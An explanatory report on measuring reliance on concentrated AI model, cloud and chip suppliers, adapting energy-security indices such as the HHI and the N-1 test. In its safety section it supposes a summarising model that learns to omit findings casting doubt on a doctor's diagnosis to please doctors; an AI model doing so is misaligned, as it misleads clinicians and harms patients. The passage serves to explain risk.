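# Measuring dependence on a few AI model, cloud and chip providers

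## What does it mean to depend on an AI provider?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence, such as hospitals, banks and ministries, usually buy access to a model made by another company. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write, summarise and answer questions. A small number of companies sell the most capable models. They rent much of their computing power from a few cloud companies, whose machines contain chips from even fewer companies.

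A user's dependence on a provider is how much the user would lose if the provider stopped serving it, given the available substitutes. A provider may stop because of a technical fault, a bankruptcy, a dispute over terms or a government order. Two of Anthropic's Claude models went out of service in June 2026, and Roytburg (2026) concluded in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that a government can shut down such a provider.

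### One request, layer by layer

Doctors at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina can use a tool named Scout to search and summarise a patient's record. A doctor types an instruction such as "summarize this admission", and Scout searches notes, laboratory results and medication lists, then returns a written answer that links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 such tasks by 2,635 users between September 2025 and early August 2026. The median answer took about 40 seconds. Each answer depends on the AI stack, the layers of supply behind an AI service.

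The doctor sees only the application. Duke's innovation institute wrote Scout, but it opens inside the record system of Epic, a Wisconsin software company. Epic has 42% of the hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. It also sells its own summary feature, which clinicians were using more than 16 million times a month in early 2026.

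The application passes the relevant text to a model. Yeh and colleagues estimated Scout's costs from the prices of OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which suggests that Duke's requests go to Azure. OpenAI's main rivals in frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are Anthropic and Google. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai also supply large models.

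An AI model needs a computer to run it, and for most users that computer is in a cloud company's data centre. Amazon leads the cloud market, but Microsoft and Google are growing faster, according to market research reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten cloud suppliers in the same quarter, so a company can sell at one layer and buy at the next. Cloud companies also own all or part of some model developers. *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (TechTalks, 2026) lists Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, Amazon's stake in Anthropic and Google's ownership of DeepMind.

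The data centre runs the model on accelerators, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Nvidia sells most of them, and AMD is its main direct competitor. Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium. All four companies outsource the manufacture of their most advanced chips, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, which also joins the processor to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet scanners to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes these steps as chokepoints, meaning that one or very few parties control each step and buyers have no ready substitute.

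Factories and data centres depend in turn on electricity and minerals. Electricity usually comes from a regional grid, and the difficulty is capacity more than any one seller's share. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection. Mineral supply can be much more concentrated. China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal chipmakers use in small amounts. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes economic research, also counts cooling systems and broadband networks among the physical parts of AI supply. A hospital whose network connection fails loses access to its cloud model, just as it would if the developer closed.

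### Direct and indirect dependency

If Scout does run on Azure, Duke depends directly on Microsoft, because Duke's requests go to Microsoft's machines. It depends indirectly on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, though it may never have signed a contract with them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise by drawing organisations as points and supply relations as arrows. A supplier's direct dependents are one arrow away, and its indirect dependents are connected to it through other organisations. One recorded chain runs from OpenAI through a Microsoft Azure licence to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

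The map covers 4,520 organisations and is based on public documents, so it misses private deals. It also shows that one organisation supplies another, but not how much the buyer would lose if the supply stopped. The same kind of arrow can represent a trivial purchase or a service that a firm would close without.

Indirect dependence is easy to overlook because different suppliers may rely on the same company. The news site Forkast describes Anthropic's computing supply, which includes Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and chips from AMD and Nvidia, as a portfolio that should survive any single supply failure. But TSMC has manufactured accelerators for all four designers. A long stoppage at its factories in Taiwan would delay replacements for all four companies' chips, though existing machines would keep running.

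Anthropic's position shows that dependency can run both ways. It has committed at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI for future computing, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, put the two clouds' share of Anthropic's sales at 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026. A customer who buys Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore needs both companies to keep operating and to continue their partnership.

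### Closed and open-weight models

A user's options after losing a supplier depend partly on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Either company can change, restrict or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on hardware they choose.

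Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan took the second route because its rules keep patient data inside a closed network. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes the hospital's single server, which has eight Nvidia H200 chips and runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. The model scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, and the server can handle 16 requests at once. The system has run on the hospital network since 14 September 2026. It does not yet read patient records directly, so staff have to supply exported files.

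If Moonshot AI disappeared tomorrow, Kimi K2.6 would keep running at the hospital in Sapporo. But the hospital would still want newer models, and all three models it considered came from Chinese developers. It would also eventually need replacement chips. Open weights therefore make dependence on a model supplier occasional rather than daily, but barely change dependence on chipmakers.

### Dependency, market concentration and market power

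Discussions of AI suppliers often confuse market concentration, dependency and market power. Market concentration is high when a few sellers have most of the sales. Dependency is how much a buyer would lose if supply stopped. Market power is a seller's ability to profitably raise prices above the competitive level.

Two invented clinics show how far these can diverge. The first buys in a country where ten model companies each have a tenth of the market, so none can charge much more than the rest. But the clinic has built its record summaries on one company's model, and has tested its instructions and obtained security approval only for that model. If the company closes, the clinic has no summaries until it has tested and approved a replacement. That could take months. Duke's security and governance review of Scout ran from January to April 2026, although a change of model alone might go faster.

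The second clinic buys in a country with only two model companies. It has approved both, tests both every month and can send all its requests to either, so the staff barely notice when one closes. This makes it safer than the first clinic, which is wholly dependent despite buying in a competitive market. But the second clinic is safe only if the surviving company has enough capacity for all the customers who switch to it at once, and the clinic cannot check this from its own contracts.

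Stanford's hospitals come close to the second clinic. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that staff could choose among 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in a secure internal application. Stanford's record-summary system, ChatEHR, can also work with different models, and the hospital retests each automated task when a model behind it changes or goes out of service. Stanford therefore has substitutes at the model layer, but staff still reach the models through the hospital's secure cloud infrastructure, so a fault there could cut off several at once.

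Prices are a poor guide to dependence. Yeh and colleagues note that the price of the frontier models behind Scout fell by more than 70% after its first deployment, which hardly suggests growing market power. Over roughly the same period, from February to July 2026, monthly use of Scout rose about tenfold, so Duke had more to lose if it lost access to the models, even though it was paying less per task.

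The estimated model fees for the 11 months were about $131,000, so a doubling of prices would have cost a multi-hospital system another $131,000. A withdrawal would have slowed clinicians down. In an earlier randomised trial, Scout cut the time clinicians needed for a task by 37.6%, so the same tasks would take about 60% longer without it. That figure is a crude estimate of dependency for the tasks in the trial. It assumes that the only substitute is a doctor reading the chart, and that the doctor has time to do so.

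Akimitsu makes the same point about raw materials, with a formula. When an input's price changes by a small percentage, the product's cost changes by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. Suppose gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip. If its price tripled and the factory used as much as before, the chip would cost 0.2% more. If the gallium supply stopped, the factory could not make the chip. Akimitsu also warns, following the economist Carl Shapiro, that high concentration does not prove market power, because firms may have won more customers by being efficient.

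### Why borrow from energy security?

Countries that import their fuel faced this problem long before AI buyers did. Oil and gas are vital, a limited number of exporters sell them, and an importer cannot quickly build a new supply. After Arab producers cut deliveries in 1973, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency oil stocks. Analysts developed indices of how diversified a country's suppliers are and how much political risk they carry. Engineers and regulators added stress tests, such as checking whether a gas network could still meet peak demand after losing its largest source. The underlying idea is older. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a large state can turn a smaller partner's trade dependence into political power. That same year he introduced the sum of squared shares, the basis of a standard concentration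 index.

These measures suit AI because they assess what happens to a buyer when a source fails. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach for governments in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, arguing that almost no country can own the whole stack, so each should map its dependencies layer by layer and diversify where it can. Akimitsu has already applied a concentration index across the stack. The full set of energy measures, including stress tests, has no published application to AI, so extending it means using illustrations as well as established results. The fit is also imperfect, because a country can store oil but nobody can store a closed model's future answers. Energy measures also deal mostly with supply that stops, whereas a model can keep answering after its behaviour has gone wrong.

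### What reliance on a few suppliers means for safety

The most obvious danger is system-wide failure. If many hospitals, banks and public offices use the same model or cloud, one fault can stop them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, an input or a design. Backup plans that look sound individually can then fail together too, because every user switches to the same alternative.

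An AI service can also do harm while it is running normally. Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does or aims at and what the people responsible for it intend. A system is misaligned if it pursues a goal, or shows a pattern of behaviour, that those people did not intend and would reject if they understood it. Ordinary mistakes are different, because limited ability may be enough to explain them. For example, Shah and colleagues estimated that each ChatEHR summary contained on average 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Suppose instead that training had rewarded summaries that doctors liked, and the model had learned to leave out findings that cast doubt on a doctor's earlier diagnosis, even though it was able to include them. That would be misalignment, although an outsider might struggle to distinguish it from ordinary mistakes after reading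 only a handful of summaries. Researchers also disagree about whether the developer's, the user's or the public's intentions should count.

Unwanted behaviour in an AI model is a local problem if only one hospital uses the model. But when thousands of organisations use the same model, or models that share training data or methods, the same behaviour can appear in all of them. This is called correlated misalignment. Buying from a second company helps only if its models do not share the fault.

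Concentration may also help the people who oversee AI. A regulator can inspect five developers more easily than five thousand, and a safety rule imposed on a major provider affects everyone who depends on it. Akimitsu cites a 2024 argument by Sastry and colleagues that computing power is unusually governable because authorities can detect it, count it and deny access to it, and because very few firms produce it. But concentration also gives providers leverage over governments. For example, a government whose hospitals depend on one company's model will hesitate to order that company to switch it off.

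## How do energy analysts measure the security of supply?

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) introduced an index of how far a country's trade relied on one or a few partners. He squared each partner's share, added the squares and took the square root of the total. The index rises when shares become more unequal and also when there are fewer partners. The Gini coefficient, which statisticians already used, measures only inequality. It is zero for a country that buys half its fuel from each of two neighbours, even though two governments control all its fuel.

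Orris Herfindahl used the same sum, without the square root, in a 1950 thesis on the American steel industry. The economist Gideon Rosenbluth then named it after Herfindahl, and admitted the mistake in 1961, according to Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020). Hirschman complained in 1964 that people named the index after either Gini, who had not invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it. Economists now call the version without the square root the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI.

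### The HHI and the effective number of suppliers

Take two invented countries that import all their gas. Country A buys a third from each of three exporters. Country B buys 60% from one exporter and 10% from each of four others. If pᵢ is the share of exporter i, and Σ means adding up over all exporters, then:

HHI = Σ pᵢ²

For Country A this is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.333. For Country B it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, so Country B is more concentrated although it has more suppliers. With shares in percent, the figures become 3,333 and 4,000.

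The index is the sum of two parts. The first is 1 divided by the number of suppliers, which is the lowest value the index can take with that many suppliers. The second is the sum of the squared gaps between each supplier's share and the average share. Country A's index comes entirely from having few suppliers. Half of Country B's index (0.20) comes from having only five suppliers, and the other half comes from their unequal sizes.

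In 1969 the economist Morris Adelman proposed dividing 1 by the HHI, which gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same HHI (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019, *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*). This effective number of suppliers is 3 for Country A and 2.5 for Country B.

Adajar and colleagues justify squaring the shares with an idea from ecology, where the sum of the squares is known as Simpson's index. It is the chance that two animals picked at random belong to the same species. Likewise, in Country B, two randomly chosen cubic metres of gas have a 40% chance of coming from the same exporter.

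Economists have a second justification for the HHI, based on a simplified market in which several firms sell an identical product and each chooses its output assuming that its rivals will not change theirs. In this market, the firms' combined profit before fixed costs, as a share of revenue, equals the HHI divided by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%). With an HHI of 0.40, that share is 20% if the elasticity is 2, and 80% if it is 0.5. So even in the theory that best supports the HHI, buyers' ability to do without the product matters as much as concentration.

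### A threshold made for mergers

Articles about concentrated markets often cite the threshold of 1,800 from American merger control. Under the current version, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Officials presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a firm with 20% of sales that buys one with 5% adds 200 points.

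In 1982, officials set the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market at an HHI of 1,800, which is equivalent to about 5.6 equal firms. They raised it to 2,500, or four equal firms, in 2010 and later returned it to 1,800. A market with five equal sellers, which has an HHI of 2,000, therefore left the "highly concentrated" class and later rejoined it without any change in the market itself.

Officials set the 1,800 threshold to judge whether a change of ownership would weaken competition, not to measure dependency. They calculate concentration from all sales in a market, whereas an importer worried about losing its gas supply needs the shares of its own purchases. Country A and Country B are both far above 1,800, but that alone does not show whether either could keep its homes warm.

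### When two indices disagree

Energy analysts also use the Shannon-Wiener index, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity −ln p rises as the share p falls, from 0.51 for a share of 60% to 2.30 for a share of 10%. The index averages these values, weighting each by its share. A higher value means more diversity, whereas a higher HHI means less. Country A scores 1.10 and Country B scores 1.23.

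Raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of H turns the index into an effective number of suppliers, which is 3 for Country A and 3.41 for Country B. Country B is more diverse by this measure, although the HHI gave the opposite ranking.

The disagreement comes from the four small exporters. They contribute only 0.04 of Country B's HHI of 0.40, because squaring shrinks small shares, but they contribute 0.92 of its Shannon-Wiener score of 1.23. Finkelstein and Friedberg, in *Reply to Professor Stigler*, considered the HHI's insensitivity to small firms a defect that made the index a poor guide to trends in concentration.

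The better index for an importer depends on the danger it faces. If Country B's main exporter stops, the country loses 60% of its gas, while Country A can lose at most a third from a single exporter. The HHI reflects that difference. But Country B would still have four working contracts it could try to expand, while Country A would have two. The Shannon-Wiener index gives more weight to these remaining contracts. Andy Stirling, a British researcher on energy policy, found good reasons in 1998 to prefer the Shannon-Wiener index for combining the number of options with their evenness. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) reports that most researchers have nevertheless used Simpson's version.

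Both effective numbers are Hill numbers, a family named after the ecologist Mark Hill. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) describes how a single setting, q, controls the weight of rare types. At q = 0 the formula counts suppliers, at q = 1 it gives the Shannon-Wiener number, and at q = 2 it gives Adelman's. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share. Country A scores 3 at every setting. Country B scores 5 at q = 0, 3.41 at q = 1 and 2.5 at q = 2, and its score approaches 1.67 as q grows.

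*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that some ecologists recommend publishing the whole series as a profile. An energy analyst who publishes only one of these numbers is choosing how much weight to give small suppliers.

### How different are the suppliers?

None of these formulas accounts for how similar the suppliers are. Stirling divided diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of options, balance is how evenly a buyer spreads its purchases over them, and disparity is how much the options differ. His example, which Estève and colleagues retell, compares two electricity systems. One uses deep-mined hard coal, nuclear power and wind. The other uses deep-mined hard coal, opencast hard coal and brown coal in the same proportions. Both have the same HHI, but a problem with coal would affect all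 of the second system.

Stirling's formula builds on work by the statistician C. R. Rao. The Rao-Stirling index takes each pair of suppliers, multiplies their two shares, multiplies the result by their disparity and adds up the results:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The disparity dᵢⱼ runs from 0 for two suppliers that are alike in every relevant way to 1 for two that have nothing in common. The calculations here count each pair once. Some researchers count each pair in both directions, which doubles every score but leaves the ranking unchanged.

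Suppose first that all the exporters are completely different, so every disparity is 1. Country A scores 0.333 and Country B scores 0.30, the same ranking as under the HHI. Now suppose that two of Country A's exporters send their gas through the same pipeline, while the third delivers by ship. If the disparity between the two pipeline exporters is 0.2, Country A's score falls to (0.2 + 1 + 1)/9 = 0.244. Country B, whose exporters all use separate routes, stays at 0.30 and now ranks higher.

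| Measure | Country A | Country B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 3 | 5 | B |
| Largest share | 33% | 60% | A |
| HHI | 0.333 | 0.40 | A |
| Effective number from the HHI | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Shannon-Wiener index | 1.10 | 1.23 | B |
| Effective number from Shannon-Wiener | 3 | 3.41 | B |
| Rao-Stirling, all suppliers fully different | 0.333 | 0.30 | A |
| Rao-Stirling, with A's shared pipeline | 0.244 | 0.30 | B |

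The last row depends on a judgement about the disparity between the two pipeline exporters. At a disparity of 0.7, the countries would tie, and above that Country A would lead again. Van Dam notes that researchers can calculate disparity values in many ways and that the choice is often ad hoc.

The mathematician Ronald Rousseau found another difficulty with the Rao-Stirling index, which does not always rise when shares become more equal. For example, if Country A buys half its gas by ship and a quarter from each pipeline exporter, its shares become less equal but its score rises from 0.244 to 0.263. In *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018) measured variety, balance and disparity separately and multiplied the results, so that each property would count on its own. Country A's higher score makes sense for a gas importer,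 though, because buying more by ship protects it against a fault in the shared pipeline.

A more serious weakness of the Rao-Stirling index is that it compares suppliers only in pairs. Van Dam's example has three industries that each employ three occupations, but it also applies to three gas exporters that each rely on three facilities. All three exporters could share a single facility, or each pair could share a different one. The disparity within each pair is the same in both cases, so the index gives them the same score.

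van Dam's own measure does separate them, but it gives the higher diversity score to the arrangement with one facility common to all, because that arrangement contains seven different facilities instead of six. For security of supply this is the wrong way round. If the common facility fails, all three exporters stop, whereas in the other arrangement no single fault stops more than two. An analyst looking for common-cause failures therefore needs a list of the shared parts as well as a diversity score. The same would apply to AI models that come from different companies but share training data.

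### Adding politics and imports

Energy researchers have adjusted these indices because the same share of supply can pose different risks in different places. Anne Neumann, who studied European gas markets, multiplied each exporter's term in the Shannon-Wiener index by that exporter's political stability rating. If the main exporter to Country B is rated 0.5 and all others are rated 1, Country B's score drops from 1.23 to 1.07, just below Country A's score of 1.10.

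The adjustment's penalty for political risk shrinks when a country becomes heavily dependent on an unstable exporter, even though the danger grows. This happens because the term −p ln p is largest when p is about 37% and shrinks as the share rises further. Halving it lowers the country's score by 0.15 points when the unstable exporter supplies 60% of the gas, but by only 0.05 when it supplies 90%. The total score would still be lower at 90%, because so little gas would come from anyone else.

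Jansen and colleagues (2004) dealt with imports in *Designing Indicators of Long-Term Energy Supply Security*. They applied the Shannon-Wiener index to a country's mix of fuels, then multiplied each fuel's term by a correction:

c = 1 − m (1 − S/Sₘₐₓ)

Here m is the imported share of the fuel, S is the diversity of the import sources, and Sₘₐₓ is the highest possible value of S. If a country imports 80% of its gas from one exporter, S is zero and c is 0.2, so gas adds a fifth as much to the score as it would if it were all produced at home. If the country spreads the same imports evenly over all possible sources, c is 1 and there is no penalty. Further versions of the indicator also account for the political stability of exporting regions and the depletion of their reserves.

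In *Measuring the energy security implications of fossil fuel resource concentration* (2010), Nicolas Lefèvre measured two dangers separately. For fuels traded at market prices, the main danger is a price rise that affects every buyer. He therefore squared each exporter's share of the international market, multiplied the square by a political risk rating and weighted the result by how much of the fuel a country uses. For pipeline gas sold under contracts linked to the oil price, the danger is a shortage, because the gas price cannot rise quickly enough to balance supply and demand. He measured this danger by the share of a country's energy that comes from such gas.

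These corrections bring the indices closer to measuring dependency, but they add political judgements. A general stability rating also cannot show whether an exporter is in a dispute with a particular customer.

### The N-1 test

An index of shares does not show whether enough gas would be left after a failure. Engineers test this directly by removing the largest piece of equipment from the calculation and comparing what remains with demand. The gas supply rules of the European Union (2017), known as Regulation 2017/1938, make this N-1 test a legal standard:

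N-1 = (EP + P + S + LNG − I) / D × 100%

The result must be at least 100%. Every term is in millions of cubic metres a day:

- EP is the capacity of all pipelines that bring gas across the border.
- P is the most that domestic gas fields can produce.
- S is the fastest rate at which storage sites can release gas.
- LNG is the most that terminals for liquefied gas can send into the network.
- I is the capacity of the largest single piece of infrastructure, which the calculation removes.
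- D is total demand on an exceptionally cold day, of a kind that occurs once in 20 years.

A hypothetical country has border capacity of 60, production of 10, storage of 30 and LNG capacity of 20. Its largest pipeline carries 40 and its peak demand is 75. Without that pipeline, the country could meet (120 − 40)/75, or 107%, of its peak demand, so it passes.

The regulation also covers common-cause failures. It counts several pipelines as one if they connect to the same upstream or downstream equipment and operators cannot run them separately. Suppose the country's largest pipeline shares a compressor station with another that carries 15. Then I is 55 and the result is 87%, so the country fails. It can respond by building more capacity or arranging for customers to use less. If large factories agree to use 10 less on the coldest days, the regulation lets the country subtract this from demand,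 and the result becomes 65/65, or 100%.

An expansion of Romania's largest underground gas store shows how governments use the N-1 result. The project had a European grant of €38 million and was meant to raise the site's daily withdrawal capacity by more than 40% and Romania's N-1 result from 106.3% to 114.6%. These figures come from the European Commission's *EU energy security* (2025), an evaluation of the EU's gas and electricity rules.

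The test removes only one pipeline, so it doesn't show the effect of losing an exporter that supplies several. It covers a single day, so a storage site that could empty in a month counts as much as one that could last all winter. It also counts the full capacity of the remaining pipelines and terminals, whether or not there is gas to fill them.

### The loss of Russian gas

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut most of its pipeline gas to the EU over the following months. The European Commission concluded that the 2017 regulation had not been effective enough, because it was designed for short crises and not for a prolonged loss of the largest supplier.

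On 1 November 2021, before the invasion, the EU's gas storage sites were only 77% full because Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, had not filled the sites it controlled. The N-1 formula counts how fast a site can release gas, and the regulation requires results for sites that are 30% full as well as completely full. But the weakness here was that the supplier that might fail also controlled part of the backup.

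The EU then passed emergency laws on gas storage and demand. Storage sites were 95% full before the winter of 2022, and gas use fell by more than 15%. No member state had to cut off customers. Earlier investment in pipelines that can carry gas in both directions also helped, because operators could send gas from west to east. Most of these projects date from the years after the 2008–09 gas crisis. Pipeline operators brought ten more into service between 2017 and 2024, and the six with published costs cost €286 million in total. However, the European Commission warns that it often cannot separate the effect of its rules from that of markets and events.

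Germany, the best-known case, got about 55% of its gas from Russia before the war. That share alone puts its HHI between 0.30, if the rest came from countless tiny suppliers, and 0.51, if it came from a single exporter. This is equivalent to having between 2 and 3.3 suppliers of equal size. Any of the usual indices would have shown a serious exposure.

These measures would not have shown how much the German economy would suffer from losing Russian energy. In March 2022, Bachmann and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's output by between 0.5% and 3%, while some business leaders feared economic collapse. Much of the disagreement was about the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms and households can replace gas with something else.

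A simplified calculation shows how much substitution matters. Suppose gas makes up 1% of an economy's costs and its supply falls by 30%. If nobody can replace any gas, output falls by 30%. In a standard production model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, which still makes gas very hard to replace, output falls by 2.3%. With an elasticity of 1, it falls by 0.4%. The HHI is the same in all three cases.

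Two of the forecasters, Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick, reviewed the outcome with Georg Zachmann in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany had replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries and cut its gas consumption by about 20%. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. Output fell sharply in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but total industrial production declined only slightly. The economy had a mild recession and then stagnated.

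The result supports the forecasters, although two of the reviewers were judging their own prediction and conditions were easier than those the forecasters had modelled. Russia reduced deliveries in stages and stopped the main pipeline to Germany only at the end of August 2022, which gave companies months to adapt. The following winter was also mild. A sudden stop in a cold January would have left companies much less time to find substitutes.

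Even so, ease of substitution explains the scale of the damage much better than the concentration indices do. The indices correctly showed where Germany was exposed, but they did not measure spare LNG on the world market or whether factories could switch fuels or import a gas-intensive ingredient instead of making it. Working out how much weight each factor deserves would require comparing many countries with different index values and different options for replacing gas.

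### Diversity and security

Some critics object that a more diverse supply is not always more secure. A country that buys everything from one dependable exporter has an HHI of 1, the worst possible score. If it moves half its purchases to an exporter that often fails to deliver, its HHI improves to 0.5, but its supply is interrupted more often. Diversifying can also cost more, because the buyer no longer gets all of its supply from the cheapest source.

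Countries with more varied energy supplies can have a less stable fuel mix. In *Energy pathway variety and the progress of the energy transition in European countries*, Abadi, Mastrandrea and colleagues (2025) calculated the HHI for the routes by which energy enters and leaves the systems of 29 countries. Countries with more varied routes had larger yearly swings in their share of non-renewable energy. These swings do not measure interruptions of supply.

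Stirling had replied to the main objection in *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* (1994) and later work. He agreed that diversity is only one route to security and that it has drawbacks. If planners know how likely each source is to fail, they can choose the most reliable ones and may need little diversity. But planners often do not know the probabilities, and sometimes they have not thought of the event that will cause the failure. In Stirling's view, diversity is most useful under this kind of ignorance, because it limits the loss without anyone having to predict which source will fail.

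Germany's reliance on Russian gas fits that argument. Moscow had delivered gas to West Germany through the last two decades of the Cold War, and many German politicians and executives took this record as proof that Russia was reliable. A planner who weighted suppliers by past deliveries would have rated Russia highly in 2021. A limit on any one supplier's share would have reduced Germany's exposure without a forecast of the war, but Germany would have had to buy more expensive gas in the years when nothing went wrong.

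## How can these measures be adapted to AI?

Gas importers can measure their dependence using meters that record how many cubic metres arrive from each exporter. AI users have no such record. Before calculating an index, an analyst has to decide whose dependence to measure, which quantity to calculate shares of, which layer of the AI stack to examine and how quickly the user must be able to switch providers. Any of these decisions can change the result more than the choice of formula does.

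These measures can be applied to an insurance company, invented here along with its figures, that uses AI to read claims, write letters, answer customers and look for fraud. It divides these tasks among four model providers: A does 40% of them, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. The insurer's HHI (the sum of the squared shares) is 0.30, which is equivalent to 3.3 suppliers of equal size. Researchers have published several of the steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence for a real AI user.

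### Whose dependency?

Suppose four insurers of equal size make up a country's whole market. If each buys all its AI from a different provider, every insurer has an HHI of 1, but the sector has an HHI of 0.25. If each insurer instead splits its AI work evenly among the same four providers, the insurers and the sector all have an HHI of 0.25.

The sector's figure is the same whether each of the four insurers relies on a different provider or they all split their AI work equally among the four, but a provider's failure has very different effects. In the first case, one insurer stops and the other three carry on as usual. In the second, every insurer loses a quarter of its AI work. Sharing is safer if insurers can manage with the remaining three quarters, but if losing a quarter stops them paying claims, a single failure stops the whole market.

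Surveys of a sector often report the percentage of firms that use each supplier, rather than market shares. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. These figures add up to 183% because many firms use several providers. Treating them as market shares and summing their squares gives 1.05, above the HHI's maximum of 1. The 76% is still useful as an upper limit on the share of surveyed firms that an OpenAI outage could affect directly. But it doesn't show how much each firm depends on OpenAI, because a firm that uses a model once a month counts the same as one whose claims department relies on it.

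A country's result also depends on how a foreign supplier is defined. *人工智能计算主权* (AI Compute Sovereignty), by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, examines how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the accelerators. It covers nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found AI accelerators in 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), in only 33 countries.

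A country's dependence on foreign providers can be low when measured by where data centres are located but high when measured by who owns them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. Suppose the insurer's four providers all run their models in its home country, but American companies operate the data centres for A, B and C, and all the chips are American designs. The insurer's foreign dependency is then 0% by location, 90% by operator and 100% by chip designer.

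### A share of what?

The insurer's 40/30/20/10 split is by number of tasks. Suppose D's model costs six times as much per task as the others, because the insurer saves it for difficult fraud cases. C's model reads long medical reports, so it processes five times as many tokens per task as the others. (A token is a word or part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token.) The insurer has also listed five functions that it cannot suspend for even a day. B's model runs four of them and A's runs one.

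| Share of | A | B | C | D | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Spending | 27% | 20% | 13% | 40% | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Tokens | 22% | 17% | 56% | 6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Critical functions | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.68 | 1.5 |

The HHI for spending is almost the same as for tasks, but the largest supplier is now D. Losing B would stop most of the work that cannot wait, whereas the insurer could postpone the fraud checks that D runs for a week. A finance director who looked only at invoices would miss this difference and worry about D.

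Critical functions fit the definition of dependency best because they come closest to what the user would lose, but they are also the hardest to count. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. According to the Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the few authorities that collect such data tend to rely on firms' own judgement of what is critical. Firms also differ in how they classify outside models that they have modified, with some reporting them as third-party systems and others as their own.

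Figures for the share of AI supplied by third parties are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third parties had supplied a third of all AI uses at British financial firms. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reported a share of 53% from the 2026 survey. That figure covers only the systems that firms consider most important, so the two surveys do not show a rise from 33% to 53%.

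### Looking behind the direct suppliers

The insurer knows its four model providers from its own contracts, but it has to ask each one where its models run to find out which companies that provider depends on. Suppose A and B both use North Cloud, C uses South Cloud, and D owns its machines. North Cloud then runs 70% of the insurer's tasks, South Cloud 20% and D's machines 10%. The HHI is 0.54, which is equivalent to 1.9 suppliers.

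Suppose also that A, B and C all run on chips from one designer, and D on chips from another. The two designers' shares are 90% and 10%, the HHI is 0.82 and the effective number is 1.2. The insurer's four contracts therefore give it the equivalent of little more than one independent source of chips.

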